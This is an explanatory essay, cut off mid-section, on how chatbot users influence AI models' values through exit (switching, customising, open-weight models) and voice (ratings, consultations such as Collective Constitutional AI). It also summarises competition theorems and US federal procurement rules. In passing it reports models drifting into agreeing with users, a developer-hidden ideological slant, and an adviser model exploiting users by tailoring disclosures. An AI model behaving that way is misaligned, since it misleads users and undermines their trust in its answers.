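# Exit and Voice: How Users Can Shape the Values of AI Models

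## Leaving, speaking up, and how a model's values are set

Companies that build AI chatbots decide how the chatbots behave by default, when a user has given no instructions about values or style. These defaults cover moral and political questions as well as tone. Users who dislike a default can get away from it, by switching to another model, customising the one they use or giving up on chatbots, or they can try to change it for everyone. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in a 1970 book about declining firms, organisations and states. People who study AI have borrowed the terms, but they disagree about which response gives users more influence.

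Take a user who asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat meat. The chatbot lays out arguments on each side and gives no verdict. She thinks the question has an answer, and it bothers her that a product with hundreds of millions of users treats it as open. She has several options:

- tell the chatbot, in its settings, to skip the balancing and reason from animal welfare
- cancel her subscription and try a rival company's model
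- download a model and run it on her own computer
- stop asking machines about ethics
- press the thumbs-down button under the answer
- write to the company, or take part in a consultation on how the model should behave
- complain in public, alone or with others

*Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) asked users to imagine what they might do about a model's values. The most common ideas involved adjusting or specifying the model's behaviour to suit themselves. Some participants wanted to understand the model's leanings better, some wanted to step back from using it, and one group thought about acting together. Because this was a design exercise, it is weak evidence about what annoyed users do in practice.

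### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* starts from an organisation whose quality is slipping. Exit means that a customer stops buying or a member quits. People can do this without coordinating, and management learns of their discontent from the sales figures. Voice means trying to change the organisation, by anything "from faint grumbling to violent protest". Hirschman thought economists had neglected voice. Milton Friedman, for example, had argued that parents could express their views on schools directly by withdrawing their children, without the "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman replied that someone with less training in economics might suppose that "the direct way of expressing views is to express them".

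Leaving and speaking up give a company different information. A cancelled subscription shows that something is wrong, but the company can't tell whether the customer objected to the answer about meat, the price or last week's outage. A customer who writes a letter gives the reason, but the letter takes time to write and the company can ignore it. A cancellation costs the company money even if nobody there wonders why the customer left.

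Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that delays leaving and so gives voice time to work. A chatbot user might be loyal because they like a model's manner or believe the company means well. A user who stays only because years of saved conversations won't transfer is avoiding the inconvenience of switching, which is different from loyalty.

Hirschman also argued that easy exit tends to weaken voice, because the people most likely to complain are the ones who leave. Brian Barry objected in 1974 that leaving and speaking up are separate decisions, so a person can do both or neither. Many users presumably dislike some answers but keep using the model without complaining.

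### Where a model's values come from

A company sets a model's values in stages, and a user's reach is different at each.

A company first trains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and the model absorbs leanings from it. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, counts the choice of data among the tools AI labs have for shaping behaviour. Later training can reverse those leanings. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) compared how a base model, which had only been through this first stage, and a version with alignment training weighed the interests of a business's stakeholders. The base model leaned towards shareholders and the aligned version towards customers and employees, and neither was close to neutral. A user who wants to escape a company's values therefore can't do so by switching to the base model, because it has leanings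 of its own, which nobody may have chosen on purpose. Users have very little influence at this stage, except through any text they wrote that ended up in the training data.

Next comes preference feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The company fits a second model, the reward model, to those judgements, so that every answer gets a score *r*, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

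1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 60% of raters like the balanced answer about meat and 40% want a verdict. The formula then scores the balanced answer higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.4, and training pushes the model towards balance for everybody, including the 40%. The score doesn't include who disagreed or why.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that pooling people's differing preferences into one reward model serves some users better than others while looking like consensus. People openly disagreed about how human a chatbot should seem and how many guardrails it should have. Even truthfulness, which seems like something everyone wants, covered different ideas of what makes a claim true. Users can express their preferences by rating answers in the chat window, but the company decides whether those ratings enter training and how much they count.

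Companies also write down the values and behaviour they want from a model, in a document called a constitution or model specification. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and its list of contributors includes several of those models. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the text directly in training, both to produce synthetic examples and to rank responses. Ranking with the document replaces part of the work done by the human raters described above.

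The company behind ChatGPT has a more rule-like text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts instructions into levels of authority, and a higher level wins when two conflict:

- Root: fixed rules that no one can override in a conversation, mostly prohibitions to do with serious harm.
- System: rules that OpenAI can vary, for example by product or by the user's age.
- Developer: instructions from businesses that build their own products on the model.
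- User: requests from the person in the conversation, along with some defaults that only an explicit instruction can change.
- Guideline: defaults that context alone can shift. A request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

OpenAI has revised the document since, most recently in August 2026, without announcing any change to these levels.

By default, the model should give a balanced answer to the question about meat. It should answer plainly when there is no real moral ambiguity, as in OpenAI's example of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. It should also argue one side of a dispute on request, so the user can get her case against meat by asking for it. But OpenAI, not the user, decides whether the question counts as contested, and anyone who wants that decided differently for other people has to persuade OpenAI.

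OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how such persuasion might change the text. Anyone on the staff can propose a change, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version. Outsiders can contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and occasional efforts to gather democratic input. (Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI was a more ambitious experiment, which trained a model on principles that members of the public had proposed and voted on.) Because the text is published, critics can check whether behaviour they dislike is a fault or intended. But OpenAI usually aims the text somewhere between the present and three months ahead, and acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match it. Critics who get the wording changed may therefore still have to wait for the models' behaviour to change.

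System instructions are added after training. The company, or a business using its model, places this text before the conversation, usually where the user can't see it. System instructions can quickly change a model's manner. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a system-prompt update in January 2026 that made one ChatGPT model's default personality more conversational. Businesses can also change the opinions a model expresses. In one example from the Model Spec, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user who asks for its view gets that opinion, possibly without knowing about the instruction.

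OpenAI defends this latitude by appealing to exit. It trusts that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". That seems plausible for restrictions, because people notice when a chatbot refuses, but less convincing for slanted answers, which give users a reason to leave only if they notice the slant.

The last stage is personalisation, which adapts a model's answers to one user. The user picks some of the settings, such as a base tone, more or less warmth, fewer emoji, or a standing set of custom instructions. The system infers others from remembered conversations. OpenAI has committed that, in its own consumer products, personalisation should never override anything above the guideline level. Truthfulness and objectivity sit one step above that level, among the defaults that only an explicit instruction can change. A remembered vegan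 diet should therefore not tilt an answer about meat, but a direct request for the vegan case should. A standing instruction to "always argue from animal welfare" looks like both an explicit instruction and a piece of personalisation, so one rule would let it override the objectivity default and the other would not.

### Kinds of exit and kinds of voice

Changing the settings is the cheapest form of exit. It takes a minute and reaches exactly as far as the company allows.

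A user who moves to a rival gets a different default, based on a different document. She also has to accept the rival model's other traits, so she may end up with a model that is firmer about animals but worse with her spreadsheets. This form of exit is the closest to what Hirschman had in mind, because the first company loses a customer.

Users who leave can go furthest by running an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. OpenAI released two in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that want to customise models on their own machines. The user writes the system instructions herself and, with enough skill, can train the model further. Her copy also stays the same unless she changes it, which no subscription offers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT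 in February 2026, and a month later automatically moved existing conversations from its GPT-5.1 models to newer ones, so even people who stayed ended up with a different model. A downloaded model still starts out with the leanings of whoever trained it.

Users can rate an answer with one click. Like exit, a low rating signals displeasure without giving a reason, but it still counts as voice because any effect it has is on the model that everyone shares.

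In an organised process, people propose, rate or vote on principles for a model, and they can give reasons and see what others think. The organiser, often the developer itself, chooses the questions and decides what to do with the result. Users can also protest publicly without being invited, by writing open letters, posting complaints, or announcing that they will all cancel unless the company reverses a decision. That last tactic combines exit and voice, as we would expect from Barry's objection.

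Personalisation is an awkward case of exit because the user leaves the default but stays with the company, which keeps her subscription and her data. In Hirschman's account, exit disciplines a firm through lost revenue, but here the company loses none. If anything it gains, since a customer who might have left is now content. The company may learn something from users' settings, such as how many people turn the warmth down, but it is under no pressure to act on it. The company also decides which settings to offer, so users can depart from the default only in ways it has already approved.

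It still counts as exit, because she has solved the problem alone and only for herself, and the next person who asks about meat gets the same answer as before. One could call it exit from a model's values but not from the firm that sets them. Arguments about "user choice" in AI often conflate the two kinds of exit.

### Two meanings of influence

Our user might want a model that suits her, one that factors in animal welfare when it helps her plan a week's dinners. Or she might want a change in the model that other people use, because she thinks millions of them are learning from it that whether animals matter is an open question. Both are kinds of influence over the values of AI models, and a person can have a lot of one without the other.

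Exit delivers the first kind of influence quickly, but it delivers the second only if enough people leave and the company notices and correctly guesses why. Voice aims at the second kind, but even when it succeeds, the person who spoke up may not like the outcome, because a default that has to serve everyone will probably be a compromise. Much of the disagreement over which route is stronger comes from people having different kinds of influence in mind.

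Researchers were writing about the choice between exit and voice in AI before chatbots were a mass product. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) described an "exit/voice dilemma" that developers face when they put a system into use. They wanted developers to ask whether users can withdraw fully, whether withdrawing carries risks, whether competing products exist, and what happens to the data of users who leave. They also wanted developers to ask whether users have clear and regular channels for proposals, whether anyone considers and tests those proposals, and whether users hear back. Favoring exit over voice means treating users more as consumers than as citizens. Dobbe and colleagues wanted developers to keep both options open, so that anyone can leave but enough people stay because they trust that they can raise concerns.

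Their main example was Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis software. The American Civil Liberties Union tested it by comparing photographs of members of Congress with arrest photographs. The software falsely matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold lower than it recommended for such a task. Whichever side was right, the people with the most to lose from a false match were not Amazon's customers. They could not close an account or switch to a rival, so voice was their only option.

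## The case for exit: choosing among competing and personalised models

Unlike the people whose faces Rekognition misread, chatbot users can usually switch to another model, so they can get what they want without first agreeing with one another.

Suppose again that 60% of users like a balanced answer about eating meat and 40% want a verdict. Any single default disappoints one of the groups. A public consultation might change which one, but the 40% will lose most votes. If two companies offer different models, both groups can get what they want right away, without having to persuade each other. This can work for much smaller minorities too, as long as they are big enough for some company to want their business or include someone who can set up an open-weight model for the rest.

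Friedman made a similar argument for letting parents choose schools, and in some ways it fits chatbots better. A family may have to move house to change schools, but a chatbot user who chooses badly can switch back in minutes. A bad collective decision, by contrast, binds everyone until somebody revises it.

Trying other models seems easy. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed chatbot users in late 2025 for *Beyond Benchmarks*. Of the 170 active users with complete data, 82.4% had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months and 52.9% had used at least three. Claude attracted people for the quality of its answers and Grok for its content policy. Choosing a model for its content policy comes close to choosing it for its values. But the survey went out mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and about four in five respondents used chatbots daily, so the general public probably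 tries fewer chatbots.

Using several models is also easier than leaving one. A participant in *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use more than one model, kept using Gemini for his hobbies because it already knew he was "crazy about birds" and he didn't want to teach another model about himself. Lower prices don't always persuade people to switch either. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch models with little technical effort. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the text there at an average of $1.86 per million tokens (fragments of words), against $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. The paper attributes the premium partly to the difficulty of migrating, which it predicts will slow switching but not prevent it. Users who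 dislike a model's values face the same difficulty, and will leave only if they dislike those values enough to accept it.

### When no company is on the user's side

The argument so far assumes that some company wants to give the user what she wants, but perhaps none does. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that competition can still serve her well if the companies' interests diverge from hers in different directions.

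Their user, Alice, has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on something she can't observe. She might be a doctor who has to pick a treatment without knowing exactly what is wrong with the patient. She has some of the evidence and the AI models have some. Each model's provider also cares what she does, but doesn't want quite what she wants. The game runs as follows:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model will reply at every point in any conversation. Releasing a trained model is roughly this kind of commitment, because the weights then stay the same.
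2. Alice learns the rules and decides how to question the models.
3. A case arrives, and Alice and the models each see their part of the evidence.
4. They talk for a fixed number of rounds. Alice acts, and she and the providers all receive payoffs that depend on her action and on the truth.

Providers choose their rules knowing that Alice will respond to them. The theorems describe the game's Nash equilibria, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own rule. The benchmark is what Alice would get from a perfectly aligned provider, one that wants exactly what she wants.

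Write *u*(*a*, *y*) for the value to Alice of action *a* when the truth is *y*, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) for its value to provider *i*. The providers satisfy the paper's "market alignment" condition if there are weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every truth

−ε ≤ *w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*) ≤ ε

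Some weighted average of the providers' interests has to match Alice's to within ε, ignoring a constant, but no single provider's interests have to be close to hers. Alice doesn't need to know the weights or compute the average, since the weights only describe the market she is in.

### Two drug companies

Collina and colleagues give the example of medical models whose makers also sell drugs. To put numbers on it, suppose there are two companies, and each one's model adds 0.2 to the value of its maker's drug. For one patient the values might be:

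| | Value to the patient | Company A's model | Company B's model | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Drug B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Company B's model ranks the drugs in the wrong order. The average puts both drugs 0.1 too high, so the gap between them is correct. Setting *c* to −0.1 removes the excess, and the condition holds with ε = 0.

The companies' incentives then push them towards honesty. Suppose half of all patients do better on drug A by this margin and half do better on drug B. The doctor can't tell which patients are which and relies on company A's model, which recommends drug A to everyone. Her patients get 0.55 on average. Company A gets 0.75, because it receives the bonus every time, and company B gets 0.55.

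Company B could instead release a model that always names the better drug. The doctor would switch to it, her patients would get 0.6, and company B would get 0.7, since half of the prescriptions would then be for its drug. Company A would also fall to 0.7, but it couldn't win her back, because no other model could give her better recommendations. This works even if nobody at company B cares about the doctor's aims.

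Now suppose both companies profit from any prescription, so both models add 0.2 to every drug and nothing to waiting. Every weighted average of the two models then has the same 0.2 bonus for drugs. The constant can at best divide this error equally between drugs and waiting, so ε can't fall below 0.1.

This lets a bad equilibrium survive. Suppose half of the patients would get 0.6 from waiting and 0.5 from either drug, while the other half would get 0.5 from waiting and 0.8 from either drug. Both models recommend a drug to everyone. The doctor can't tell the two groups apart, and drugs are worth 0.65 on average while waiting is worth only 0.55, so she follows their advice. Honest advice would be worth 0.7 to her. But a company that offered it would win the doctor and lower its own payoff from 0.85 to 0.8.

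The original bonuses cause a milder version of this problem when waiting is an option. On average, they add 0.1 to each drug and nothing to waiting, so the biases cancel fully only when every option is somebody's product.

The same goes for moral and political leanings. If one model leans left and another right, a user whose views lie between them may do well. But if all the companies share a leaning, perhaps because they trained on similar text or fear the same bad press, adding another company like them doesn't help. Our user who wants a verdict on meat couldn't get one by switching models if every company preferred its model not to give one.

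### The three theorems

In the first main result (Theorem 1), Alice consults all the models. If a perfectly aligned model could lead her to the best action that the combined evidence supports, then in every equilibrium her expected payoff is at most 2ε below what that model would give her.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which Alice falls short by more than 2ε. If any provider switched to the conversation rule that an aligned provider would use, Alice's payoff would rise by more than 2ε. One weighted average of the providers' payoffs tracks Alice's payoff to within ε, both before and after the switch, so that average would rise too. But in equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so no weighted average of their payoffs can rise. Therefore no such equilibrium exists. The argument also needs Alice to act the same way whichever provider switches, which she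 does if all she learns is the best action.

Theorem 5 covers a less calculating user. In each round Alice honestly reports how good she currently thinks each action is. At the end she picks an action with probability proportional to e^(λμ), where μ is its estimated value, so she favours better actions without always choosing the best one. The theorem also requires her evidence and the models' evidence to be substitutes, meaning roughly that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. She then loses, compared with knowing all the evidence and acting on it perfectly, at most the sum of 2ε, log(number of actions)/λ for her imperfect choosing, and an estimation error that shrinks as the conversation gets longer.

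That estimation error shrinks very slowly. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and even with only two actions, the formula guarantees Alice a payoff above zero only after more than a billion rounds of conversation. Real conversations may go far better than this worst case, but the theorem gives no practical assurance that they will.

Theorem 6 is closest to choosing a subscription. Alice evaluates all the models, picks the one that will serve her best on average, and uses only that one. She again gets at least the aligned benchmark minus 2ε, with no assumptions about how the evidence is divided.

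Having several biased sources is not enough unless they compete by responding to each other, as Collina and colleagues show with a courtroom example. A judge faces a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3, and she scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. One adviser benefits only from convictions and the other only from acquittals, and their interests add up exactly to hers. But each designs its advice as if the other didn't exist. The prosecution's adviser reveals nothing, because the judge would convict without further information. The defence's adviser reports all innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent. Using both reports, the judge averages 5/3, whereas full information would have given her 2.

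### Do models differ enough?

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of models can match a person's preferences better than any single model. Their first test used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. A language model prompted to act as an ordinary person with common sense supplied the "human" scores. The "providers" were the same model run with 100 rewordings of that prompt. The best weighted combination of all 100 had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single provider.

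The same test on MovieLens film ratings used real people's average ratings as the target. The best combination cut the error by about 75%, or 71% if the weights had to add up to 1. A plain average did worse than the best single provider, so the weights mattered. The fits used about 18 of the 100 providers for ETHICS and 26 for MovieLens.

Rewording one model's instructions is a poor substitute for competition between companies, and the ETHICS experiment involved no real people. Collina and colleagues got similar results when they built providers from six more distinct outlooks for each dataset, such as those of a utilitarian and a legal analyst for ETHICS.

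The third test is more relevant here. It uses OpinionQA, which contains Americans' answers to survey questions on subjects like gender, race and climate, along with answers from nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen respondents in each of four surveys, the best weighted combination of models came closer to a person's answers than the best single model, and adding models generally reduced the error. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the test can't show whether today's products still differ in useful ways. All three tests also measure average error, while the theorems' condition limits the worst-case error.

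Finally, they simulated competition among up to six providers, using small tables of payoffs. Even in the worst equilibrium, Alice never fell below the level the theorem guarantees. In most cases, adding a second provider substantially improved her payoff, which suggests that a market might not need many companies, as long as they differ.

### What the user has to be able to judge

The theorems require Alice to know how each model behaves, use it in the best possible way and draw correct conclusions from its answers. To pick a single model, she also has to work out how well each would serve her across all the questions she will ask. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is highly stylised, and that even finding an equilibrium of such a game would be computationally hard.

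A hospital could come fairly close to this by testing each model on old cases whose outcomes it knows. It is much harder to see how our user would test a model's advice on whether to eat meat. She has no known answers to check against, so she'll probably judge the models by whether their answers seem sensible, and a model can do well on that test by telling her what she already believes. Companies compete on what users select for, so if users can't recognise better advice, a company has little reason to supply it.

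The providers in the model care about what Alice does but, unlike real companies, earn nothing from being chosen. Hirschman's firms respond to exit because they lose revenue. Real AI companies want subscribers as well as influence, so they have another reason to win users over, though again by whatever standard users apply.

Alice's payoff also depends only on her own decision. The theorems are about whether she gets a model that serves her, which is the first of the two kinds of influence described earlier. They don't cover a user who cares about what millions of other people hear from models about animals.

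### Models fitted to each user

Alice can represent many users only if they all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to users who want different things. It compares markets where providers can treat each user differently with markets where everyone gets the same model.

With personalisation, every user does about as well in every equilibrium as she would with an aligned provider that had only the information all the relevant providers share. This again requires a condition about weighted combinations, which must now hold for each user separately, and it also requires providers' interests to split into separate parts for separate users. Under these conditions, if any user were doing badly, some provider could gain by offering her a better model without changing what anyone else got.

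When each provider must offer everyone the same model, competition can leave every user with useless models. Imagine two providers and two users. One provider wants the first user to be well informed but cares more about keeping the second uninformed. The other provider has the same preferences with the users swapped. Any useful public model would inform both users, so both providers release useless ones, and neither can gain by switching. A new user can also disrupt a market that was working well, because providers may start withholding information from everyone to influence the newcomer. With personalisation, existing users keep the guarantee they had before the newcomer arrived.

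This is a good argument for personalisation, but only where users can leave. The paper notes earlier research in which a single adviser with private access to each user can exploit them individually by tailoring what it discloses. Competition prevents this because a rival can offer the exploited user something better. Someone who customises her chatbot but would never leave the company therefore can't count on the theorem.

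Some users are also harder to serve. Using OpinionQA again, Collina and colleagues treated demographic groups as users and found that the "very conservative" group was consistently the hardest ideological group to match with a mix of models. The error for the hardest group was 5 to 20% above average, depending on how they divided the population. Minorities can be served in this market without winning a vote, but only if the models differ in ways that matter to them.

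A public model can recover most of the benefits of personalisation by asking users about themselves. Under a stricter condition, in which each provider's interests are a weighted sum of the users' interests, a provider could use only the first round of conversation to find out what kind of user it is dealing with, and then follow the best policy for that kind. Users would have no reason to lie.

### Picking a perspective openly

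In a December 2025 essay for the newsletter Free Systems, *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, the political scientist Andrew Hall proposed that chatbots ask users which perspective they want and label the one they pick. His example is a user who asks whether the law should restrict gender-affirming care for minors, then presses the chatbot on what she personally should think. The chatbot could infer from her history that she supports trans inclusion and give her the best case against restrictions. She might find the answer convincing without noticing that it took a side or learning that several European countries have adopted more restrictive guidelines.

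Hall's main objection to inferring people's politics is that models get it wrong in a predictable direction. People asking political questions may be angry or undecided, or may just be testing the model, and a model that guesses what they want to hear will drift towards agreeing with them. He points to April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable. In his own research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, Democrats and Republicans each favoured answers that leaned their way over those that leaned the other way, but both liked neutral answers best.

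Hall built a rough web app that gives a neutral answer first and then lets the user request the same analysis from a named political viewpoint. He also sketched three ways to put the choice into an ordinary chatbot:

- The chatbot answers, then invites the user to see a deeper analysis from an openly political persona. This gets in the way least, but people may rarely accept the invitation.
- The chatbot shows answers from different viewpoints side by side. Users can't miss the disagreement, but they get more to read, and someone has to decide which viewpoints to show.
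- The user picks a persona from a marketplace before asking anything political. This is the most explicit choice, and a tiresome one when most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Users might also forget what they had picked, or end up in an echo chamber.

An open menu would help with one weak point in the theorems, since users could see the perspectives and compare them more easily. But whoever writes the menu still has a lot of power. One reader asked Hall why his app offered five perspectives, including Libertarian and MAGA, but not Green, social democrat or old-school Republican. Hall suggests that companies could write the personas with political groups, let third parties publish their own, or base them on the texts and speeches of well-known politicians. Any of these would make crude caricatures less likely, though a company would still have to curate or rank the options.

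Hall doesn't yet know whether people would use such a menu or learn more from it. He lists both as questions for companies to test, along with how much engagement they would lose by asking people to choose. He also discloses consulting income from a16z crypto and from Meta, which makes chatbots. This income is relevant because he argues that companies should respond to political disagreement with more product options, although Meta might not welcome a design that could reduce engagement.

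### Slant on request in US federal guidance

Hall was responding to guidance the White House budget office had issued the week before. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told federal agencies how to carry out President Trump's July executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers must not deliberately give a model a partisan or ideological slant, except in judgments the user has asked for or can easily find out about.

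This exempts a slant the user asks for, so a civil servant could request the libertarian case against a regulation without the vendor breaking the rule. It also seems to exempt some slants nobody asked for, as long as the user can easily find out about them. Under the order, vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. An instruction to argue against affirmative action would presumably break the rule if the vendor hid it, but might not if the vendor disclosed it.

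The guidance never mentions inferring what users want, though Hall reads it as encouraging companies to do so. A slant that a model has inferred from a user's old conversations is also hard to describe as either prompted or readily accessible.

The guidance covers only what the government buys, and the order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how private-sector models work. National security systems are exempt, though the budget office encourages agencies to apply the requirements there too. The guidance lapses after two years unless the office extends it. Within those limits, the government is acting as a very large customer that threatens to leave and explains why. Its size lets it combine exit and voice in a way that no individual subscriber can. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break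 the principles, and vendors must provide a channel for feedback.

It can also bring its own idea of neutrality. The executive order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, but the budget office's restatement of the principle omits it.

The rules have continued to spread through federal purchasing. In August 2026, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). According to Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026), the agency's final language took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry groups had requested. The Pentagon issued its own guidance the same month to support the two principles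 (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

Hickok (2026) criticised the budget office's guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. If federal agencies have to rely on a vendor's own tests to judge whether a model is neutral, someone choosing a chatbot at home has even less evidence.

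## The case for voice: writing the model's rules together

Someone who can't tell whether a chatbot is neutral has no reason to leave it for a more neutral one. She will get the default, and so will anyone who never opens the settings or who talks to a model on a bank's website without knowing which company made it. The case for voice starts with these people, because a wider choice of models helps only those who go looking, while a change to a default reaches everyone who uses it.

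If our user wants other people to get a different answer about meat, she has to persuade the company and probably many other users.

### What ratings and cancellations leave out

A company can also learn more from voice than from exit. Suppose, as before, that 60% of raters prefer the balanced answer and 40% want a verdict. If the 60% barely care and the 40% care a great deal, a verdict may be the better default. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, the 60% might value balance 0.1 more than a verdict, while the 40% value a verdict 0.9 more than balance. Changing the default to a verdict then gains 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30 per person on average. If the strengths are reversed, the change loses 0.50. Raters click the same buttons in both cases, so their clicks don't show the company which default is better.

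*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this problem is general. Except under one special assumption about how people choose, comparisons between two answers can't reliably show which is better for people on average, however many raters take part. One comparison per person also can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under some assumptions about how preferences vary, a second comparison from each person is enough to tell them apart. A cancelled subscription gives cruder information than one or two such comparisons because it compares whole products.

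Written reasons can convey more, but they are hard to use in training. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) thought open-ended comments were natural to give and informative, but that the methods of the time couldn't use them to align a model. They suggested that a language model might translate comments into formal preferences. Another option is to use a constitution, because a company can train a model directly on its sentences.

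People who argue with each other may also change their minds. Unlike a shopper, someone in a discussion has to hear why others want something different, and she may find a rule that both sides can accept.

Another argument for voice is that it may win people's consent. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued that aligning AI requires principles that people widely regard as fair, reached by a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, and doesn't require finding the true moral theory. People who lose under such a process may still accept the result. Defenders of exit could reply that staying with a company is also a kind of consent, but that seems true only of customers who noticed the rule and had a better alternative.

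### How 1,002 Americans wrote a constitution

Huang and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, put this into practice in 2023. (OpenAI's collective alignment survey and the Community Models trials came later.)

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. The company's tools didn't allow matching on race. The team admitted only people with some familiarity with generative AI, judging by what they had recently read and talked about, because pilots without this filter attracted a lot of spam. In March 2023 about 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the sample left out a large part of the public.

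Participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The instructions explained that the statements would become rules for a chatbot. People in pilots had been confused without examples, so the team supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own principles. Some of the 21 conflicted, such as one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. In all, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

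Moderation reduced the statements to 275. The team removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements too badly phrased to understand, though they rewrote some where they could. They also removed anything a constitution couldn't bring about, such as one participant's request that the AI report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. These criteria are sensible, and many of the removed statements were probably duplicates. Still, it was the researchers who decided to remove three-quarters of what the public wrote.

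### Counting agreement group by group

The team then chose among the remaining statements using a score called group-aware consensus, which favours statements with support in every opinion group. Ranking them by overall support would have let a large group outvote a small one every time.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software finds the groups. It records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It then places participants on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together, and divides the map into two to five clusters. Participants don't have to name a party or choose a side, because the software groups them by their votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* defines a group as a subset of participants who tend to agree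 with each other.

For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement as

(*A* + 1) / (*N* + 2)

where *A* is the number of people in the group who agreed and *N* is the number who voted on the statement at all. The added 1 and 2 put the estimate at one half when nobody has voted yet. The group-aware consensus is the product of these estimates across all the groups.

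Suppose there are two groups, of 80 and 20 people, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Overall support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 72 agree (90%) | 4 agree (20%) | 76% | 73/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.20 |
| Second statement | 56 agree (70%) | 14 agree (70%) | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

The first statement has more supporters, but the second scores more than twice as high. Multiplying the plain percentages would give 0.18 and 0.49, so the added numbers make little difference here.

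Under this score, a small group can block a statement but can't get one adopted alone. Suppose the 40% who want verdicts form one group and everyone else forms the other. A rule requiring verdicts might win over all of the first group and 10% of the second, for a score of about 0.1. A rule requiring balance might win over 90% of the second group but almost nobody in the first, and score even lower. Neither rule would get into the constitution, and the model's answer would depend on the rest of its training. The score also protects only the groups that the software finds, so 50 dissenters scattered through a group of 700 can lower that group's estimated agreement by only about seven percentage points.

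The 2023 participants fell into two groups. (Huang and colleagues list 708 people in one and 386 in the other, which is more than the 1,002 they report in total.) Statements scored between 0.04 and 0.96, with a median of 0.70. There was no obvious cut-off, so the team went down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, which means roughly 85% agreement in each group. With three groups, a statement with 85% agreement in each would have scored 0.61.

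Finally, the team merged overlapping statements and reworded them for training. "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response.

### How the public's model compared

The team used Constitutional AI, the method for training Claude, in which a model revises its own answers to fit written principles and then ranks answers by how well they follow the principles.

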